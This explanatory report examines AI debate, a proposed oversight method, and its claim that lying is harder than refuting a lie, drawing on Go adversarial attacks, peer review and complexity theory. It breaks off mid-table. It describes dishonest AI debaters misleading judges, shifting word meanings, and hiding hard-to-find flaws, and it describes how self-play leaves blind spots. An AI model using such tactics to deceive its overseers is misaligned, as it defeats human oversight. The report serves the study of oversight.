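# The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in AI debate

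## What the claim says and how the debate game works

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer truthfully when people cannot check the answers themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They rested its value on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

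### Work that people cannot check

A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and an AI system can learn them by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to demonstrate, but they can still recognise success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through the move, but anyone can rate its attempts, and training can push the system towards the ones rated highly.

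A problem arises when people cannot rate the result either, because it is too long to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentioned an agent working in computer security and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces a model that merely sounds truthful. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reported that AI systems could already produce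 answers to hard science questions that even experts struggled to understand.

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the person may be unable to tell whether the criticism is right, so it needs to be criticised too, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that piling explanations on explanations like this had long looked like "ridiculous epicycles". Irving then noticed that if each new explanation is an attempt to find flaws in the one before, the process becomes a two-player game with a winner and a loser, a kind of game AI systems had just become very good at.

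### The rules

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

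The judge needs an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They would also let the judge punish a debater whose opponent shows that it was misleading, even if this does not settle the original question. In their own experiments, Michael and colleagues later dropped the automatic penalty for lying, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge cannot always establish that a debater lied.

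The game differs from a trial or a school debating contest in three ways. Nobody assigns the sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood, although many later experiments do assign them so that researchers know which side is lying. A debater doesn't have to answer everything its opponent says, because exposing one flaw is enough. The two debaters are normally copies of a single model that improves by playing against itself, which keeps them equal in ability. Irving and colleagues want them equal because a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one could not refute.

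A separate model can learn to predict human judges' verdicts and stand in for them in most debates. Once training is over, users can read just the opening answer and skip the debate. The debates serve to shape that answer, since a model trained against a capable opponent should learn to open with an answer that survives attack.

### The claim and the hopes resting on it

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

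In everyday use, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that debate experiments have mostly ignored belief and counted any defence of a wrong answer as lying. They note that a debater who believes a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. The judge still has to catch the falsehood, so in this report "dishonest debater" means the side defending a false answer, whatever it believes, and "honest debater" means the side defending the true one.

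Irving and colleagues don't specify how to measure "harder" in their 2018 paper. The claim compares one player's task of building a false answer that lasts until the verdict with the other player's task of finding a reply that makes the judge reject it. The comparison also depends on who is judging. Irving and colleagues add "given a human judge" when they restate the assumption near the end of the paper, and a lie that fails to convince a physicist may persuade someone else. Michael and colleagues explain the claim by its result, which is that the strategies that win debates lead judges to good decisions rather than tricking them, confusing them or dragging the debate out forever.

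The claim is a conjecture. Irving and colleagues write that whether it is true in any particular setting "is empirical". They prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, but they describe the theorem as only an analogy. If the claim holds, they say, one can hope for three further things.

Irving and colleagues' first hope is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can while looking for details the other missed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and ideally training would end in one. The hope has to cover every equilibrium because training could settle just as easily in a dishonest one, if one existed.

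They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Training might instead cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and getting no practice at catching lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

The remaining hope is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures. If they were less capable, developers would have an ongoing reason to prefer the unsafe systems.

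None of these follows logically from the central claim. In the 2019 interview, Irving called the steps from a well-played game to a trustworthy system "large assumptions". In 2025, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, still listed much of this as unfinished: honesty must be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, and developers need evidence that a model is not deliberately avoiding winning strategies during training. Even complete success would have a limited scope. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe that a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true arguments to present, in what order and with what framing, and that they could use this freedom for their own ends.

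### One holiday, one line of argument

Irving and colleagues use the example "Where should I go on vacation?" to explain how a short debate could settle a large question. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge doesn't know whether somewhere better exists. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and Bob would win if the debate ended there.

Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge, who had not thought of the passport, now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. If the flight were ten days away, Alice could say so and the judge would return to Alaska. The debate ends when one debater gives up because they expect no further statement to change the judge's mind.

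A judge who stopped early would have been confident and possibly wrong, first about Bali and then about Alaska. So debate works only if the judge's view stops reversing before the end. Irving and colleagues accept this as a test. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end of the debate, the method is failing, and researchers can measure this by asking judges for their opinions during the debate.

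The debate about the holiday leaves out most of the relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. All the points, the replies to them and the replies to those replies form a tree, and the full reason for the right answer is the whole tree. With ten sensible options at each turn, there are a million possible debates of six statements, and the judge reads only one of them.

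A single debate can stand in for the other possible debates because the debaters choose its path. At every turn, a debater who wants to win picks the most damaging reply available. If Alice's answer survives, it has survived the best attack Bob could find, and the branches he passed over were presumably weaker. Irving and colleagues compare this to a single game of Go between strong players. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described one debater as having a tree of reasons in mind and the other as searching it for a leaf with a flaw. If the leaf where the search ends is sound, she said, the judge can have some confidence in the whole tree. Barnes added that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

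The same reasoning explains why debaters must stick to their stated answers, a rule researchers call precommitment. If Alice had answered "Wait, no...Hawaii!" when Bob proposed Bali, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. A debater who could change its answer whenever it got into trouble would never have to defend one. Under this rule, if the judge can reliably tell which of two destinations is better, Alice's only safe opening is the best destination, since Bob can beat any other by naming a better one.

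### What has to be true for lying to be harder

The passport exchange illustrates the claim. Alice falsely said that the passport could not arrive in time, and Bob refuted her with a single fact. Evidence this brief is called a short witness. Bob had to know about expedited service or look for it (the finding effort), and the judge had to confirm that the service exists and takes two weeks (the checking effort). Both were small here, but either could be large in another debate, and the claim is easier to test if we consider them separately. This report divides the claim into the four conditions below, which Irving and colleagues did not propose, and later sections test them against theory and experiment.

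1. The false answer has a flaw that a debater can state briefly.
2. The opponent can find the flaw for about as much work as the lie took to make.
3. The judge can confirm the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out.
4. True answers do not attract spurious objections (false or irrelevant criticisms) that work equally well.

In an example from Irving's 2019 interview, lying and refuting the lie both take more work as the liar gets more careful. Two people who knew quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A crude liar misstates the definition of NP, and the opponent looks it up on Wikipedia. A more cautious liar says that a suitable algorithm probably exists, and the opponent asks to see it. Nobody knows of one, so the liar has to invent it, and the opponent must then work through the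 invention until the error comes down to a piece of algebra that the judge can check, perhaps with software. One debater may need an hour to hide a mistake that would take an equally able opponent a year to find. In the extreme case, called an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly locate the error.

Debate can also fail because of the judge. People may be unable to settle even the simplest disputed fact, or they may be biased and "believe whatever they want to believe", as OpenAI put it in the 2018 announcement.

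A rough model shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a true answer and a false one look equally good to the judge until somebody objects. Let *f* be the chance that the opponent of a false answer finds a real, briefly stated flaw in it, *j* the chance that the judge upholds a real flaw, and *s* the chance that the judge upholds a spurious objection after hearing the reply. A true answer falls with probability *s*, because its opponent has only spurious objections to offer. A false answer falls with probability *fj* + (1 − *f*)*s*, because an opponent who misses the real flaw can still try a spurious one. Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of telling the truth:

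*f*(*j* − *s*)

With *f* and *j* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.3, the advantage is 0.54. If real flaws become hard to find and *f* drops to 0.1, the advantage shrinks to 0.06, and even a perfect judge would raise it only to 0.1. If the judge upholds spurious objections as often as real ones, the advantage is zero, no matter how good the critic is.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, makes a similar division in the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and asks how hard the lie is to find and how easily the judge will recognise the refutation. Demski also allows that every argument, even a good one, may have a "pseudo-defeater" that convinces the judge at first. Demski's version of the game is not zero-sum. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive objection and loses two if the opponent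 then defeats it, so calling out a lie is worth the risk only when the objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated by a dishonest reply.

Demski adds that lies differ in difficulty, which any fixed value of *f* hides. A debater trained to win will look for the easiest lie, so it helps little that the average lie is hard to sustain. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper introducing data for testing how well models detect errors, accordingly states the assumption more strictly than the 2018 paper did, saying that false claims are "reliably harder" to make than to refute. How hard this assumption is to meet depends on the question. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey compare solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant and choosing between two immigration policies. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting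 it back into the equations. But they warn that on the restaurant and immigration questions, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

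## Analogies with board games, courts and peer review

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues supported their claim partly with comparisons to the board game Go and to courtrooms. Scientific peer review is another natural comparison, because reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors did. In each case, people try to judge difficult work without redoing it.

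### Scoring a finished game

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Suppose a novice asks AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, for the best move in some position. The novice can't tell whether the answer is good, but can ask a second copy for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends. Anyone who knows the rules can then count the score.

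Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can easily see who won a game and still not know which moves were mistakes. A player who lost after making a disputed move might have lost because the move was bad, or because of a blunder fifty moves later. The result is good evidence about the move only if both sides played well from then on.

Go works as a contest because it has fixed rules, a score that anyone can count, a board that neither player can misdescribe, and equally strong players. Debate in words has only the equally strong players. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, but a judge who must reward "the most useful true thing" has to decide what counts as useful. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves and end in a numerical score. A debate ends at its length limit, even if the judge is still changing sides, and its only score is the judge's opinion. Debaters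 can also lie about almost anything, whereas Go players can't lie about where the stones are.

Irving and colleagues partly address lying about facts by letting debaters show the judge small pieces of source material, such as part of a web page, that neither debater can alter. This helps only with facts that somebody can show. They note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

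Go also gives a player who is behind a bad incentive to start a large fight that will probably make the final score worse. The fight raises the player's small chance of winning, and the size of a defeat doesn't matter. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to gamble too. Some might search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important, which would be useful, but others might mislead the judge. A judge who gave graded scores could discourage such gambles, though grading a debate is harder than naming a winner.

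### Superhuman programs that miss simple attacks

The Go analogy relies on strong players punishing bad moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a strategy that strong programs fail to punish. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then to capture the whole ring.

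The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 search steps before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 steps. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, and anyone who understands the trick can easily teach a beginner to stop it.

This resembles a debate in which a dishonest debater wins with a bad argument that an amateur could easily refute, because a superhuman opponent doesn't find the refutation. The attacker won the game, and the score is accurate. But a novice who used the result to decide which program was better at Go would pick the wrong one, and counting the score more carefully wouldn't correct the mistake.

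KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions with such rings to the program's training. By May 2023 a retrained network with 600 search steps per move had won all 400 test games against the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining local patterns, with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. This tested whether the focus on local patterns had caused the blind spot. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

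| Defended program | Its search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
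| The same program, against the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Almost all of these attackers used some version of the ring. The exception, in the top row, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. Training that attacker took only 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

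The defences made attacks take more computing power, and in one case extra search cut the attacker's wins from 81% to 4%. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. That ratio suggests that a new trick is harder to invent than to counter, which would favour honest debaters. But KataGo learned each counter only after losing many games to the trick, and a new variant then beat it again.

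Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go programs, because a program that only meets an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may never explore odd strategies. Debate would normally train its debaters the same way, so two copies of a model could share a blind spot and neither would learn to attack a certain kind of bad argument. The comparison is limited because the Go attackers trained against a frozen opponent, while a debater in training could keep adapting. Tseng and colleagues also didn't test methods that train against a varied population of opponents. Irving and colleagues warned in their 2018 announcement that self-play came with no theoretical guarantee and that debate was not a way to make systems robust to unusual inputs.

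KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its developers released the first official version to support them on July 29, 2026, and described the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The developers don't mention ring attacks in their training log, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the network alone will stop these attacks.

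Human players were still reporting odd ways to beat Go programs in 2026. That August, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese media account 三言财经, covered a livestream by Ke Jie, a Go champion who had lost 0–3 to the program AlphaGo. Ke said that people could now beat top programs by playing chaotically, as if they were fools, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The report includes no game records and doesn't identify the program version, so it is weak evidence. Ordinary good play is much less effective. A month earlier, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 by avoiding fights and securing territory, but he had a two-stone head start.

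### Expert witnesses and competitive debaters

Irving and colleagues compare AI debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors may know nothing about ballistics or accounting, but they can hear two experts and decide whose explanation is sounder. Courts resemble the proposed method more closely than Go does, because in both, people judge arguments made in ordinary language.

Irving and colleagues give no figures for how often courts reach the truth, but they write that a better understanding of when legal arguments succeed or fail would help in designing debates. Such figures are hard to get because trials usually take place when nobody has an independent way to settle the facts. One party in a court case is also often much richer than the other, so the verdict may reflect who hired the better expert. Using two copies of one model in a debate removes that imbalance.

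A lawyer has to argue for the client's side, even if it is false. AI debaters have no such duty, which Irving and colleagues count as a safety advantage. But this difference also weakens the analogy. Courts have someone committed to each side, so even if they do reach the truth, that is little evidence that two debaters who are free to choose their answers would settle on honest ones.

In competitive debating, a debater loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, so making many weak points quickly can help a debater win. Under the one-flaw rule of AI debate, a liar who makes ten claims gives the opponent ten claims to attack, and the judge only needs to follow the dispute over the weakest one.

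Judges may not apply this rule well. Irving and colleagues imagine Bob making one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point. Alice shows that the weaker point is misleading, which should win her the debate, but the judge may still side with Bob because of the emotional one. Judges would sometimes have good reason to hesitate, since refuting one of several independent pieces of weak evidence may leave the conclusion likely. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this would need testing.

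Jurors can also be biased. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues propose taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or training judges. A majority vote, as on a jury, would cancel out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not a false belief that most judges share.

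### How many planted errors reviewers catch

A scientist may spend years on a study that a reviewer assesses in a few hours. If reviewers reliably caught serious errors in that time, peer review would be good evidence that finding a flaw takes less work than producing the result. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting errors in papers and counting how many of the errors reviewers notice.

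*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that had already passed review, then sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors per paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* adds that the researchers had invited 607 reviewers and that the papers were reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

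*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several experiments with deliberately planted errors, no peer reviewer found every error and some found none. Reviewers also miss problems that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

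A debater needs to find only one flaw, so a reviewer who caught three of the nine major errors would have more than enough to win. But a careful liar would plant one error instead of nine, and the *BMJ* averages imply that a typical reviewer had about a 29% to 33% chance of catching any given major error. In the rough model from the previous section, lowering the chance of finding the flaw from 0.9 to 0.29 cuts the advantage of telling the truth from 0.54 to 0.17. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance, it would take seven of them to push the chance of catching a single error above 90%. Even seven might fail, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

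Reviewers also have less reason to search for flaws than debaters would. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* notes that most review without training or reward, whereas a debater wins by finding a flaw. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what a determined critic could do, but they do show that adding an error can take little effort. The researchers altered each paper once, and hundreds of readers missed most of the changes.

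Critics have more time after publication, and some errors are found. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, studied corrections in three leading journals between 1993 and 2014. Corrections took about 233 days in *Nature*, 232 in *PNAS* and 136 in *Science*. In their detailed review of 1,428 errors, 60% of the corrections concerned things like figures, authors and references, which needn't affect a paper's conclusions. The data don't include undetected errors.

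### Proofs that stood for years

Finding the error in a false argument can take years even in mathematics, which should be the easiest field for refutation because every step of a proof either follows or doesn't. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. This short counterexample took eleven years to find but far less time to check. A later proof showed that Kempe's conclusion was true, so a debater who relied on his argument could have lost while defending the right answer.

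A counterexample can also fail to settle a dispute. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that a theorem published by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky in 1991 could not be true. Simpson didn't identify the faulty step in their proof, so the mistake could have been in the proof or the counterexample. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they keep narrowing the dispute until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know what its terms mean but can still check whether the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. Alice can't reject one statement after another, because she has committed to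 where the first mistake is.

This procedure makes an error easier to check once somebody has found it. It would have helped little between 1879 and 1890, when nobody knew where Kempe had gone wrong. Irving and colleagues also ask whether a debater could include a step that looks logical but has a flaw the opponent misses.

### Which conditions the analogies support

Go most strongly supports the condition that the judge can confirm a flaw, because a novice can count the score. But counting depends on fixed rules and a visible board, which arguments in words usually lack. The ring attacks are evidence against the condition that an opponent can find the flaw with about as much work as the lie took.

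Courts offer some evidence that laypeople can confirm a flaw an expert points out, but no measured success rate. The planted errors and Kempe's proof support the condition that a false claim or bad argument has a flaw someone can state briefly. They also show that competent readers often miss such flaws.

None of the analogies gives much reason to think that true answers will withstand spurious objections. Lawyers have an incentive to raise such objections whenever they might work, and counts of how many planted errors peer reviewers caught don't show how often the reviewers criticised something that was correct.

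## Which false claims can be refuted with a single counterexample

Percy Heawood needed only one map to refute Alfred Kempe's method for colouring maps with four colours, because Kempe had said that it worked on every map. The false claim that some map needs five colours can't be refuted this way. Critics could colour a thousand maps with four colours each and still would not know whether the next one needed five. Only a proof that covers every possible map could refute the claim, and mathematicians had none until 1976.

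### "All" claims and "some" claims

A debater can refute the claim "all X are Y" by naming one X that is not Y, which gives the judge a short witness. To refute "some X is Y", a debater has to show that no X is Y. Checking candidates one at a time takes ten checks if there are ten, and can never finish if there are infinitely many.

One counterexample refutes an "all" claim, but no number of examples can prove one that covers infinitely many things. A "some" claim needs only one example to prove it, but it can be impossible to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives an example of each. Nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, and nobody can definitively show that unicorns don't exist, because a search that finds none in one place leaves everywhere else unsearched.

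Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on this difference. He argued that scientists can't establish a theory by collecting confirmations, but they can deduce predictions from it and check whether any fail. He counted a theory as empirical only if it rules out at least one conceivable observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he read laws of nature as prohibitions. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one such machine at a stated place and time would refute it. The place and time matter because they tell other people where to look.

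Many claims that people would want an AI system to get right are implicitly claims about every case. "This program is secure" means that no input breaks it, and "this is the cheapest flight" means that no other flight costs less. If either claim is false, one input that breaks the program or one cheaper flight is enough to refute it.

A single counterexample can't refute a false "some" claim, but the honest debater can ask for the example it says exists. Suppose Alice says that some map needs five colours, and Bob asks which one. If she names a map, Bob can colour it with four colours, and the judge only has to check that no neighbours match. If she refuses to name one, she loses. Bob's question turns her claim about infinitely many maps into a claim about one, which he can attack. The opponent in Irving's quantum computing example did the same by asking to see the algorithm.

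Scientists face the same problem with "some" claims. Chemists failed to find the element with atomic number 72 until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. The claim that such an element exists gave them little to test, but they could look for the properties Bohr predicted.

The repair puts honest debaters at a disadvantage when they know that an X exists but can't say which one it is. In a town of 400 people, at least two must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays. If Alice says so and Bob demands names, she may not be able to give any. A sensible judge would let her argue from the number of possible birthdays instead, but then the judge has to follow a general argument rather than just check two birth certificates.

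### When a counterexample hits several assumptions at once

A failed prediction can be less decisive than a counterexample in logic. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no hypothesis in physics predicts anything on its own. A physicist also relies on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

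Duhem's example was the speed of light in water. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found by experiment that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's system as a whole, but not necessarily the claim that light consists of projectiles, because the mistake could have been in what Newton assumed about the forces acting on them.

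Blaming another assumption is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the case of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the mismatch went unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

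The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the objection from physics to everything people believe. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none there could decide that the houses are made of something else, that this is a different street, or even that they are hallucinating. A judge who badly wants to keep a belief can explain away any counterexample in the same way.

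Popper accepted the objection. He wrote that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, and he listed four ways to rescue one: invent an assumption to save it, change a definition, question the reliability of the observer, or question the competence of the theorist. A debater who has claimed that all swans are white could use the first three against a photograph of a black swan, by saying that somebody dyed the bird, that a bird of that colour isn't a swan, or that the photographer is a fraud.

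He proposed rules against such rescues. Scientists should accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test, and they should treat a theory with a changed definition as a new theory and test it again. The assumption of an eighth planet meets the first rule because astronomers could check it by pointing their telescopes where the planet should be. In a debate, a similar rule would let Alice say that somebody dyed the swan but require her to defend that statement next, so Bob could ask for the swan to be washed to check for dye.

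Precommitment stops a debater from changing its answer, but the debater can still change what it says the words mean. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 in which the dishonest debater claimed to have meant whatever suited the argument at the time.

Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was like a doctor, who has to guess the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, and unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Debate is meant to let the opponent work like the watchmaker, by picking out one part of an argument and examining it alone. Barnes and colleagues say a key requirement is that the honest debater can focus on the part that contains the flaw. Under their rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a critic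 who knew that an argument was wrong but could not locate the flaw would lose.

### What each extra turn adds

Naming an X and then attacking it takes two turns. To describe longer exchanges, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes the question, *q*, and the debaters' statements as input and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Alice chooses her statements to make H output true, and Bob chooses his to make it output false.

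The table shows what such a judge can decide as the debate gets longer, with an example of a question that has each form.

| Statements | Formula | Example | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(*q*) | Does this coloured map avoid matching neighbours? | P |
| 1 | There is an *x* with H(*q*, *x*) | Are three colours enough for this map? | NP |
| 2 | There is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Is there a map of at most 50 regions that needs more than three colours? | Σ₂P |
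| 3 | There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* with H(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Can White force checkmate in two moves? | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | The same alternation, continued | Who wins from this position in Go, if the game has a move limit? | PSPACE |

When the debaters make no statements, the judge gets only the answers it could have found alone. Irving and colleagues compare this to training a system on examples that people have labelled.

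One statement from Alice lets the judge accept answers it could not have found itself. Colouring a large map with three colours may be very hard, but checking her colouring is easy. Rating a robot's backflip is a similar kind of check. If no such colouring exists, however, Alice has no equally simple way to prove it, because showing the judge one failed attempt doesn't rule out other colourings.

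Once Bob also gets a turn, Alice can draw a map and claim that every attempt to colour it with three colours leaves two neighbouring regions the same colour. The judge doesn't need to try every colouring, because Bob will present one that works if he can find it. If Bob's best attempt still has two neighbouring regions of the same colour, Alice wins.

The third statement lets Alice reply. She needs it when Bob's objection looks good but has an answer, as when he proposed Bali and she brought up the passport. Each further turn allows one more objection or reply, and theorists widely believe that each added turn makes it possible to decide problems that shorter debates can't.

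"There is a key that opens every lock" is a much stronger claim than "every lock has a key". In claims of the first form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* explains, the same witness has to work against every challenge. Alice therefore has to name her *x* before she hears Bob's *y*. If she could change her *x* afterwards, she would only have to show the weaker claim, that each *y* has some *x* that works. This is a formal reason for precommitment, whose effect Irving and colleagues measured in an experiment with images.

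Logicians used such games long before anyone proposed them for training AI. *Games and Logic* traces them to work by Leon Henkin in the 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka in the 1970s. One player chooses an example for each "some", the other chooses one for each "every", and a sentence is true if the first player can always win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* goes back further, to Aristotle, who studied the aims and rules of debating alongside his theory of valid inference.

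### What the PSPACE theorem says

PSPACE, the class in the last row of the table, contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, so it can run for a very long time without needing much memory. A counter that runs up to 2¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 bits of memory, but a computer counting a billion numbers a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

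Perfect play in Go with a move limit is in PSPACE, and so is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, if a description of its state stays short enough to store.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Their proof takes only a few lines and relies on the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of the alternating kind in the table. If the formula is true, Alice can make H output true whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always stop her. The answer therefore follows from who wins when both play perfectly.

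A short debate can check a very long simulation. A machine with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so it must either stop within that many steps or repeat itself forever. If Alice claims to know its final state, she must also give its state at the halfway point. If the final state is wrong, then either the halfway state is wrong or the machine can't get from there to the final state. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, and they continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This works as long as each step has only one possible result.

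Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could shorten ordinary arguments in the same way. In an argument with a thousand steps, a debater can state what the first half establishes, and the opponent can choose which half to discuss. Ten such choices reduce the dispute to about one step, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument.

### A debate about the number of primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues also apply the halving method to counting prime numbers, which are numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. For primes up to 16, the debate is short enough to follow by hand. There are six of them: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

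Alice falsely says that there are seven. The judge makes her give the count for each half of the range, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob picks the half with the false count, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9 to 16 |
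| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 to 16 |
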